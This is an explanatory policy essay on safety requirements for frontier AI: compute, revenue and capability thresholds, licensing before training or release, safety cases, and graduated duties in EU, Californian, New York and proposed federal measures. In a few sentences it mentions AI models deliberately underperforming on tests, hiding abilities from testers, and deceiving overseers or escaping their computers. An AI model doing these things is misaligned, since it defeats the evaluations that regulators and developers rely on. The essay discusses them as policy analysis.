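# Safety requirements for advanced AI that lower catastrophic risk without shutting developers out

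## How a safety hurdle decides who may build advanced AI

A safety hurdle is any legal requirement that a developer must meet to build, use or release an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Depending on the law, the developer may have to publish its safety plans, admit inspectors, buy insurance or wait for permission. Airlines, drug makers, banks and power companies have long worked under such requirements, but they are recent for AI. The United States in 2023 and the European Union in 2024 adopted early versions aimed at frontier models, the general-purpose systems near the limit of current capability. President Trump later rescinded the American version, an executive order, and several American states have since written or debated their own rules.

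A safety hurdle is meant to stop projects that could cause very large harm, or at least make them safer. It is also a barrier to entry, a cost or rule that keeps some newcomers out of the market. If the hurdle is too low, dangerous projects pass, and if it is too high, only a few rich firms remain. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) raise two useful questions about any proposal: would compliance materially reduce the harm in question at a feasible cost, and can developers comply at all?

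### From disclosure to prohibition

Disclosure is the lightest hurdle. The developer publishes information about its model, or gives that information to a government, and continues its work. Registration also requires the developer to enter itself and its model in an official database, usually with details of the model's design, size and training data. The developer may not operate an unregistered model. The authority learns that the project exists but does not judge it.

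In an audit, a regulator or a private assessor judges the developer's practices against a safety standard. The law behind the audit determines whether a bad result stops the project or only produces a critical report. A financial guarantee requires the developer to show that it could pay for harm it might cause, through an insurance policy, a bond or a minimum level of assets. Private insurers then partly decide who may build, since an insurer that declines to offer cover can end a project that no official has examined.

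Under a licensing system, an activity is illegal until an authority permits it. A licence is meant to prevent a developer from breaking a rule rather than penalise it afterwards, as ordinary enforcement does. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely, which resembles the approval of a new drug, from a licence to develop one. It cites the special certificates that experimental aircraft need before test flights as a precedent for licensing development. Under a ban, developers cannot apply for permission. Proposed bans have ranged from halting work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to prohibiting only the open release of models above a certain capacity.

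The order is rough, and a hurdle's legal name does not reliably show how high it is. American law speaks of pesticide "registration", but the Environmental Protection Agency approves each product after weighing its costs and benefits in detail, which amounts to licensing. Guha and colleagues point out that a disclosure duty can also work as a licence or a ban if the required information is so expensive to assemble that only a few developers can supply it. Weak enforcement lowers a hurdle. They cite a sample of American clinical trials in which almost 55 per cent violated federal reporting rules because officials avoided imposing the penalties, which could reach thousands of dollars a day for late reporting. The real height of a hurdle depends on who can refuse permission and what happens to a developer that goes ahead anyway.

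### What triggers the duty

Few proposals place the same duties on everyone. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already held more than 120,000 of them when Guha and colleagues wrote, and they warn that even a small share of these could overwhelm a register. Lawmakers therefore choose a threshold, which is a value of some measurable quantity above which heavier duties begin. Under American banking law, for example, the Federal Reserve gives closer scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to set thresholds for AI. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed a state bill on frontier models.

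American bills often define their scope by training computation, the cost of that computation or revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The other main option is tested capability. The four criteria differ most in how early anyone can measure them.

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one NVIDIA A100, a processor common in AI training, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> in a week. Ten thousand of them at full theoretical speed would need about a year to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. The European Union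 set its line ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer can estimate the total before training begins, from the model's design and the amount of data, and has commercial reasons to do so carefully. The company that rents out the processors can also check the figure without seeing the model. The European law counts later refinement of the model, while Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, arguing that refinement in 2024 usually took about 1 per cent as much computation.

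Development spending can also be known in advance, from the budget. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a training run costs roughly $7 million at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and $70 million at 10<sup>26</sup>, at the rental prices of the time and excluding staff and preliminary experiments. The total depends on which expenses are counted and what discount the developer negotiated, and Bommasani and colleagues consider monetary cost hard to calibrate across developers. The computation a dollar buys on AI processors has doubled about every two years, so a fixed dollar threshold exempts larger and larger models over time, while a fixed FLOP threshold covers developers with smaller and smaller budgets.

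Revenue is the easiest of the four to find, because last year's accounts are available before the new model is built. But it describes the company rather than the model, which is why Bommasani and colleagues caution against generic measures of developer size. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built highly influential models, and OpenAI and Anthropic were also small by headcount, whereas a huge firm in another industry may only be trying AI out. A revenue test makes sense when the aim is to spare start-ups, and lawmakers can combine it with another measure. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a 2025 Californian bill reserves its most extensive duties for developers with both very large training runs and over $500 million in annual revenue.

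Tested capability, such as whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, comes closest to what regulators worry about, but it is the only measure that nobody can take before the model exists. Forecasts of capability are unreliable, and even tests of a finished model leave doubt because a developer may pick the tests that suit it, a model may underperform on purpose, and failure to find an ability does not prove its absence. Guha and colleagues add that users can raise a model's capability after release through further training, better prompts or connections to other software, so a regulator may clear a model and later discover that it belonged above the threshold.

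A developer that learns only after release that a law covers it cannot go back and take more care over its training data. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend two stages. Training computation serves as an easy first filter to identify whose models need closer examination, and capability tests then determine which safety measures the developer must take. Bommasani and colleagues agree that computation should not be the only criterion. In principle, a regulator could instead base the threshold on risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes from both computation and capability. But risk estimates are still too immature to decide who is covered, because the technology has so little history.

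Someone other than the developer must also be able to check the measurement. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether the rules applied to them and many showed no sign of complying.

### Two ways to get the threshold wrong

A threshold can miss a dangerous project or burden a harmless one. Suppose four developers each plan a model, and we could know which models are dangerous. Model A will use 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and is harmless, model B will use 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and is dangerous, model C will use 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> and is harmless, and model D will use 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> and is dangerous.

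| Threshold (FLOP) | Models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models burdened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | A, B, C, D | 0 | 2 (A, C) |
| 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | B, C, D | 0 | 1 (C) |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | D | 1 (B) | 0 |

No value gives zero in both columns, because the dangerous model B uses less computation than the harmless model C, so any value high enough to exempt C also exempts B.

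Which error is preferable depends on how much loss each causes. Let *L* be the expected harm that the hurdle would have averted had it covered a dangerous model, and *c* the loss from putting a harmless one through it. The total loss from a threshold is then *L* times the number of dangerous models missed plus *c* times the number of harmless models burdened. Of the thresholds in the last two rows of the table, the lower is better if *L* exceeds *c*. If there were a hundred harmless models in C's place, it would be better only if *L* exceeded 100*c*. A short notification form makes *c* small, which justifies a low threshold, while a licence that takes a year makes *c* large. Heim and Koessler likewise conclude that, other things equal, the stricter the requirement, the higher the threshold should be.

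Real regulators have no all-knowing observer, and the California Report explains why their thresholds will always be somewhat inaccurate. Most risks rise continuously, but a threshold splits developers into two groups at a single point. A model just under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is not meaningfully safer than one just over it. Officials must also use something they can count, such as computation, as a proxy for a danger they cannot fully measure. More computation tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and the last depends heavily on who uses the model and how.

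When Bommasani and colleagues invited comments on a draft of their report, some reviewers called computation thresholds necessary and others wanted them rejected more firmly, but everyone who addressed them conceded that they had serious flaws. One commenter, LawAI, argued that a law needs some threshold but any threshold will become obsolete, so lawmakers should make it quick and easy to revise. The final report recommends that regulators be able to replace the metric itself as well as update the numbers.

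That request matters because moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, whereas better information can reduce both. In the example, a regulator could set a low first threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>, test all four models, and then release A and C from further duties. The developers of these harmless models would face only a test instead of the full regime. The European law similarly lets a developer above the threshold try to show that its model does not pose the risk the law presumes. The benefit depends on how well the tests can tell B from C.

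### Three ways to shut a developer out

Developers can lose access for legal, financial or practical reasons. The clearest case is legal exclusion, in which the authority refuses or revokes a licence. Even without a licensing system, a regulator may have the power to bar an offender from the market.

Financial exclusion happens when a developer could satisfy the authority but cannot afford to. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an opinion piece from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, makes the usual argument that OpenAI or Anthropic can absorb the cost of approval before release far more easily than a start-up can. Supporters of licensing also see this problem, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments subsidise compliance for smaller organisations.

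Developers can be shut out in practice if permission comes too late to be of use. A new company may run out of money while it waits, or a rival may take its customers. Licensing would need a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and testing standards. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), estimates that these would take months, if not years, to establish. If licences became mandatory before the agency could process applications, every newcomer would be shut out, however safe its plans. Updates raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because developers revise their models often and somebody has to decide which revisions are large enough to need a new application.

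Only legal exclusion is meant to depend on whether the project is dangerous. A hurdle works as intended when an authority turns away a reckless developer. Cost and delay affect careful and careless applicants alike, and a rich, careless firm can outlast both. Counting the developers a hurdle has driven out is therefore no guide to safety unless the count also includes why they left.

### Fifty casualties and extinction

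Much of the debate concerns existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. American laws and bills use the wider category of catastrophic risk, which they typically define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, some 160 million times the 50-death threshold.

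An event that killed everyone would also meet the legal definition, and some precautions, such as security that prevents model theft, reduce both catastrophic and existential risk. But a developer can satisfy a duty to assess catastrophic risk by thoroughly studying a cyberattack on a hospital network, without ever examining whether people could permanently lose control of the model. A hurdle meant to reduce existential risk has to name the scenarios that could lead to an existential catastrophe and require evidence about them.

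A safety hurdle also has to work before the harm occurs. Fines, lawsuits and insurance payments require survivors and a functioning court. The prospect of them may still change a developer's behaviour in advance, but a company can lose no more than it owns, which is tiny compared with the harm. Heim and Koessler point out that withdrawing a model cannot undo irreversible damage, so regulators need measures of risk that they can apply in advance. For some dangers, even a hurdle at release comes too late. Anderljung and colleagues note that thieves may steal a model before its release, and that companies often use new models internally first.

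In the comparison of the two errors, *L* counts only the harm that the hurdle would avert, so the enormous harm at stake in existential risk does not by itself justify a heavy burden. If a dangerous project can move to another country, or reach the same capability with less computation than the legal threshold, the hurdle averts little of that harm, while the careful developers who stayed still bear the full burden.

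## The case for requiring a licence before training or release

Supporters of licensing argue that the safety check has to come before training or release because nobody can undo or compensate for some harms, such as the theft of a dangerous model or the spread of an engineered disease. They would require the developer to show that the step is safe, rather than require a regulator to prove that it is not, because the developer wants to take the step and knows most about it.

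### Why permission comes first

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for licensing frontier AI, opens with the case of an American medicine from 1937. The maker tested it for flavour, appearance and smell, then shipped 633 crates. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than a hundred people died before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered the rest. The next year Congress required drug makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new product.

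An AI model would be harder to recall than the bottles, which inspectors could collect by travelling round the country. A trained model is in effect one computer file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without having paid to train it. *Frontier AI Regulation* adds that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and that once a model is widely used, its developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it.

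The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Under ordinary enforcement, a regulator has to show that a product is dangerous, so a doubtful model stays on sale, whereas a licence requirement holds it back. Suppose tests on twenty finished models show that two are dangerous and eight are harmless, but give unclear results for the other ten. A competent regulator would stop the two and pass the eight under either system. If one of the unclear ten is dangerous, the licence requirement stops it but also holds back nine harmless models. With *L* again standing for the harm averted by stopping a dangerous model and *c* for the loss from holding back a harmless one, licensing is better if *L* exceeds 9*c*.

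Supporters believe *L* is large enough to justify requiring a licence. But if the tests never improve, the nine harmless models may wait indefinitely, and *c* grows every month they wait. Better tests would leave fewer models in the unclear group and so reduce the disagreement, which is a good reason for *Certified Safe* to make better evaluation techniques one of its three urgent recommendations.

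A licence requirement also gives developers a reason to hand over data on time, because they need permission to proceed. Officials who rely on penalties must find offenders and impose them, and the American officials responsible for clinical-trial reports often failed to do so. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends that lawmakers consider an approval step in any regulatory system, as a way to obtain information and compliance.

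A developer that tests thoroughly may lose customers to one that does not. *Certified Safe* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to hurry through tests to meet a launch date. If every frontier developer in a country must pass the same tests to get a licence, none gains a domestic advantage by skipping them, though foreign rivals still might.

A person can accept this argument without expecting extinction. In an interview for Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called talk of human extinction "over the top". He worried instead about groups of AI agents taking over a bank or a hospital, and he faulted a rival bill for concentrating on reports after an incident. The case for a licence is weaker for that kind of harm, because the argument from irreversibility applies fully only to the worst outcomes. A hospital can often restore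 its systems and sue, so supporters of a licence have to show that it would work better than insurance and liability.

### From application to release

*Certified Safe* takes most of its procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves each new type of aircraft before the manufacturer may produce and sell it. The process would begin when a developer plans to train a model with more computation than some large threshold.

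The developer first applies for a Training Authorization. Its application describes the model, sets out a timetable and estimates how the model's abilities will grow during training. The regulator verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. There is no model to test yet, so the regulator judges the developer's preparations. If the regulator refuses, the developer may not lawfully begin training. The developer loses time and the money it spent on planning, but it has not yet paid for the training run.

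The risk of theft is a large part of the reason to require a licence so early. *Certified Safe* cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found that even heavy spending on security might not keep out the most capable states. A regulator that first examined a model just before release would be too late to require better security during development.

The regulator then oversees training. The developer can save copies of the unfinished model, known as checkpoints, and test whether its abilities are growing as forecast. Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer draw up a document called the Certification Basis. The regulator lists the requirements the model must meet before release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. If one requirement were that the model must not help amateurs make a pathogen, the developer might plan a trial comparing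 amateurs who use the model with amateurs who have only a search engine.

After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator verifies the results. A model that meets every requirement receives a deployment card, which states the conditions of lawful release, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards. For example, a card might allow a monitored chat service but forbid putting the weights online.

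A refusal at this second gate makes release illegal, but the model already exists, so the developer can alter it and try again, or use it quietly inside the company. *Certified Safe* identifies such unsanctioned deployment as one of five major challenges. The others are writing a complete list of requirements, designing experiments that reliably show that each one is met, the risk that a computation threshold covers safe models too, and the burden of the process.

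Writing the requirements in the Certification Basis before the final tests helps a newcomer, because the regulator has less room to invent an objection at the end. But the regulator and the developer write them during training, after the developer has committed its money. An established firm can spread the risk of a refusal over several models, whereas a start-up may have only one.

### The safety case

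Many supporters of licensing want the regulator to judge a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write safety cases, and AI companies now use the term too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that his company had to be able to make "very confident safety cases", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

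A safety case has a main claim at the top, smaller claims that together support it, and evidence under each. For a chat service, the main claim might be that the model does not materially raise the chance of a biological attack. It could rest on four smaller claims:

- Amateurs who used the model in a trial got no further than amateurs who used a search engine.
- The testers tried hard enough, including by training the model further, to bring out any hidden ability.
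- Thieves cannot take the weights and remove the safeguards.
- The developer will notice and respond if users find a new way to misuse the model.

Laying the argument out like this shows a reviewer where it could fail. If the main claim needs all four parts, and the reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each and treats them as independent, then confidence in the whole is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 81 per cent. To reach 99 per cent overall, the reviewer would need to be about 99.75 per cent sure of every part. Adding a second, independent argument helps much more than refining the first, because two independent arguments that each deserve 81 per cent confidence would both fail only about 3 or 4 per cent of the time.

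In practice, the arguments are seldom independent. A model that hides an ability from its testers could defeat both lines of argument at once, and nobody knows how to reliably estimate how likely that is. The overall estimate may therefore look far more precise than the evidence allows. Existential risk is even harder to estimate, because no developer can test a permanent loss of control. The case has to rest on indirect evidence, such as tests of whether the model can escape its computer or deceive its overseers.

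In a safety case, the developer chooses the whole argument, including its claims, whereas in the procedure in *Certified Safe* the regulator sets the requirements and the developer supplies experiments. That freedom could help a newcomer whose model works differently from the established ones, since a fixed list of requirements tends to reflect the products the regulator had in mind. It also helps developers who can afford the best writers of safety cases. A regulator that reads the developer's document without running its own tests will find it hard to tell a sound argument from one that only seems sound because skilled writers prepared it.

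### How far the proposals go

Much of the later debate goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose many authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It presents licensing as one option, alongside a supervisory authority that could identify and punish offenders. It covers only general-purpose models that could have dangerous abilities. It excludes specialised models, even those that design toxic chemicals, because the authors think narrower rules suit such systems better. They concede that their definition of the models covered is not precise enough for a statute.

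In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework that called for an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Their later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, is milder. It covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days and would impose fines of at least $1 million a day for non-compliance, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. CircleID's *U.S. Senators Push for Federal Oversight of Advanced AI Systems* says that a developer must submit safety data and may not deploy a system without complying. On that description, developers must cooperate with the tests but could still release a model that did badly in them.

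ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with extinction risk, goes further than either senator. It proposes separate licences for training a model, operating large computing facilities and building significant new applications on a licensed model. The training licence would be required from 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Licensing computing facilities would give officials another way to find developers that never applied. But the lower threshold would cover training runs whose computation cost about $7 million in 2024, a sum that many start-ups can raise.

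Senator Warner has proposed two versions of a government check. His July 2026 bill defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health (Senator Warner's office, 2026). Developers would have to register such models and give the weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* puts the fine for ignoring these duties at no less than $100,000 for each day the model remains available.

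His second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, as Roll Call reported in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security faced an imminent threat. None of these reported duties requires developers to wait for approval. If the board found a breach during the 45 days, it could presumably enforce its standards, but it would bear the burden of proof.

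On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas objected. One objection defeats such a request (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), so the defeat does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill. Roll Call reports that Cruz thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges" and a provision on state laws. He was working on a separate bill about catastrophic risk.

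| Proposal | What the government could do | What spares smaller developers |
|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Refuse permission to train or to release | A high computation threshold |
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework, 2023 | Refuse a licence | A focus on sophisticated or high-risk models |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Test the model and bar release if the developer does not cooperate | A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
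| ControlAI | Refuse any of three licences | A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Warner's bill of July 2026 | Examine the weights for 21 days and fine offenders | A definition limited to dangerous abilities |
| AI Safety Board bill, September 2026 | Examine the model for 45 days and enforce standards | Duties for frontier developers only, and a fixed notice period |

The bills have thus kept the early look at the model and mostly dropped the veto. One exception was a draft from Senate negotiators that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a framework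 that keeps something close to a veto. Independent auditors would verify that a developer met federal safeguards before it released a covered model (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

Requiring approval only before release also does not address the earlier risks of theft and internal use. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter to the Senate that asks for models to be examined before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Of the designs in the table, *Certified Safe* and ControlAI's plan clearly require approval before training. Warner's periods of 21 and 45 days are both counted back from release, when a company may already have been using the model for months.

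*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump, who can veto what they pass, has so far preferred voluntary steps. His June 2026 order only suggests that companies give the government 30 days to review a model before release (Semafor, *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*). OpenAI's recommendations that month included mandatory review.

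### Whether newcomers could still get in

Supporters of licensing answer the objection that it would close the market by proposing a narrow scope, a fast track for plainly harmless models, lower tiers that require only reporting, and deadlines for decisions. Newcomers need these measures whether they want to build a modest product well below the frontier or challenge the leading firms.

A narrow licence requirement protects small developers well, at least at first. Under a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a company that trains a small model to read invoices would not need a licence. But if the computation that a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, the requirement will gradually reach the firms it was meant to spare, unless someone raises the threshold. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which cost about $70 million in 2024, would cost about $35 million in 2026 and $17.5 million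 in 2028. The cost of a run at ControlAI's threshold would fall from $7 million to $3.5 million and then $1.75 million over the same period.

The capability test in Warner's July bill does not become outdated in this way, but it is harder for a small developer to use. A founder cannot easily tell whether a stranger could modify her finished model to perform well at a dangerous task, so she may consult a lawyer even when the model is harmless.

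Narrowing the scope of a licence requirement does not help a new company that wants to compete with OpenAI. The company must train a model above any sensible threshold, so it faces the same process as OpenAI but has less money and no experience of regulators.

A fast track would let a developer above the threshold skip most of the process by showing that its model is plainly harmless. It would best suit large specialised systems, such as a weather-forecasting model. The fast track would correct some of the errors that come from using a computation threshold, a problem that *Certified Safe* leaves largely to future research on better filters. A general-purpose model could not qualify so easily, because its wide range of uses makes it hard to show that it is harmless. The exemption must also end if the developer retrains the model for wider use. Otherwise, a careless firm could qualify with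 a narrow model and broaden it afterwards.

Under a lower tier that requires only reporting, a growing developer files basic information and continues its work. This keeps the cost of entry small and lets a company learn to deal with the regulator before much depends on it. But if a full licence requires much more than the short form, developers have a reason to stop just below the threshold, and firms that might have grown stay small.

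Deadlines for the regulator's decision are the only device that really helps a new developer, which will run out of money sooner than an established one. Their effect depends on what happens if the regulator misses them. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to deny an application, after which the drug could be sold. Congress lengthened the period to 180 days in 1962. Approval by default protects new developers, but it returns the burden of proof to the regulator, when licensing was supposed to put it on the developer. Refusal by default keeps the burden on the developer but gives applicants little assurance of a timely decision.

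The agency needs enough staff to keep that promise. If it can examine ten models a year but receives fourteen applications a year, eight will be waiting after two years, and the next applicant will wait more than nine months for its review to begin. Opponents expect such backlogs to be normal and think no agency could run a licensing system well. The bills with a fixed notice period largely avoid the queue. Under the reported terms of the AI Safety Board bill, a developer that has complied with the standards can release its model on the forty-sixth day, even if the board hasn't finished its review.

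Fines are a poor substitute for the power to refuse a licence, because they stop small firms but not large ones. The minimum fine of $1 million a day in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would use up a start-up's $20 million in 20 days. A company earning billions could sell a forbidden model for a year and pay $365 million, unless officials chose to go well above the minimum. The $100,000 a day in Warner's July bill would come to $36.5 million over the same year, about half the 2024 cost of the computation for one run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

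## The case for duties that grow with the developer's size

Under a licensing system, a developer above the threshold has to wait for an official's decision. Supporters of graduated duties would let anyone start without that wait. A new company would have few duties at first and take on more as it trains larger models, spends more or earns more. By the time it has to publish a safety plan or hire an outside assessor, it should have the money and staff to do so.

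Suppose a full safety programme costs $5 million a year. That is a quarter of the budget of a company that spends $20 million a year, but only 0.05 per cent of the budget of one that spends $10 billion. Graduated duties also let officials concentrate on a few firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten American developers at the frontier, and they expect governments to lack technical expertise for years even if money is plentiful.

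In exchange, society gives up checking projects before they begin. The trade is reasonable only if larger developers pose more danger, so that the developers best able to meet the duties are also the ones that most need watching.

### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers as businesses, whichever models they build. They made this argument in a paper they wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, before Ball joined the White House's science office.

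Their main example of the opposite approach is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and, after an amendment, only those that cost at least $100 million in computation. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

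They also doubt that anyone can count training computation consistently. A legislature would have to decide whether to include computation used for generating artificial training data, repeating a failed run, or continuing to train a model after release. Two states could decide differently, so the same model could be covered by the law in one but not the other. Developers could also arrange their training to stay just under the threshold. A company's annual research spending changes more slowly, and lawmakers without technical training can understand it.

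Many dangers also come from the way a company behaves. It may hire a saboteur, quietly abolish its own safety committee or fail to guard a valuable algorithm. Two of its models may be dangerous only in combination, for example a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. A regulator that examined each model separately might pass both.

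Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks. American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, and manufacturers seldom do anything that makes a drug riskier after it leaves the factory. But a safe financial product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's internal procedures fail. An AI service is more like the bank's product, because the developer keeps changing it while attackers keep looking for weaknesses.

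Unlike a capability trigger, a spending trigger also doesn't discourage testing, because a company that spends $1 billion a year owes the same duties whatever its tests show. If duties instead begin when a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. The definition in Senator Warner's July bill has this weakness because it depends on what a model can do.

Regulating uses instead of developers would spread the burden much further. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required companies to assess the impact of any AI system that materially affected a person's access to work, credit or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

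Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Because planned spending counts, a well-funded newcomer would owe duties before its first large training run. But the argument settles only who owes duties. Those duties could range from publishing test results to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo, so a supporter of licensing could accept the whole argument and still want large firms to be licensed.

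### Six laws and bills

Most American lawmakers have combined the two approaches, using computation to identify frontier developers and then revenue or spending to pick out the large ones. California's SB 53, which replaced the vetoed SB 1047, set the pattern. It relies on disclosure, and the California State Assembly's analysis calls it "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor. CSIS, a think tank that compared frontier laws in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will detect and reduce catastrophic risks.

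OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026 proposes making the state pattern national through "reverse federalism", in which Congress writes recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). At about the same time, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's frontier-model provisions closely tracked the laws of California and New York and a bill in Illinois.

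In July the two representatives introduced a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Anthropic has shown congressional offices its own draft, which Politico published in October. A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represents the proposals in the company's *Advanced AI Framework* (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The thresholds and duties in the last row of the table come from that framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June.

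| Law or bill | Who owes the duties | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on the European market | Test and secure the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026; two weeks to notify the European Commission after reaching the threshold |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; "large" ones also have over $500 million in annual revenue | All: publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days. Large: also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
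| New York RAISE Act | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Safety framework, reports on models and incidents, protection for whistleblowers | Awaiting the governor's signature in mid-2026 |
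| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, in three tiers by revenue and spending | From reports on models and incidents to outside assessment of safety | One year after enactment, or 90 days after a firm enters a higher tier |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with over $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion in annual AI research spending | Test for four kinds of risk, publish a framework and six-monthly risk reports, report incidents within 15 days, hire an outside evaluator | Outside evaluation within six months of enactment |

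The European law has no revenue or spending test, so a start-up and a large company with equally large models face the same main duties. The American measures spare smaller companies but define them differently. California counts only revenue, in a single year. The middle tier of the FRONTIER Act has a spending condition as well as a revenue test of more than $50 million over three years. That averages about $17 million a year, one-thirtieth of California's threshold.

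These differences would matter if Congress passed the bill, because it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of that clause. A frontier developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI over three years counts as large in California, but it would fall into the lowest federal tier and no longer need a safety framework. A developer with $60 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over the same period does not count as large in California, but it would fall into a higher federal tier and need a safety framework.

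### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The lowest tier consists of every developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Later refinement of the model counts towards the total. (The printed bill garbles the number as "10✖26", and Trahan's summary gives the correct figure.)

When such a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report that describes the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk made under a safety framework. Since developers in the lowest tier do not need a framework, their reports may contain no risk assessment.

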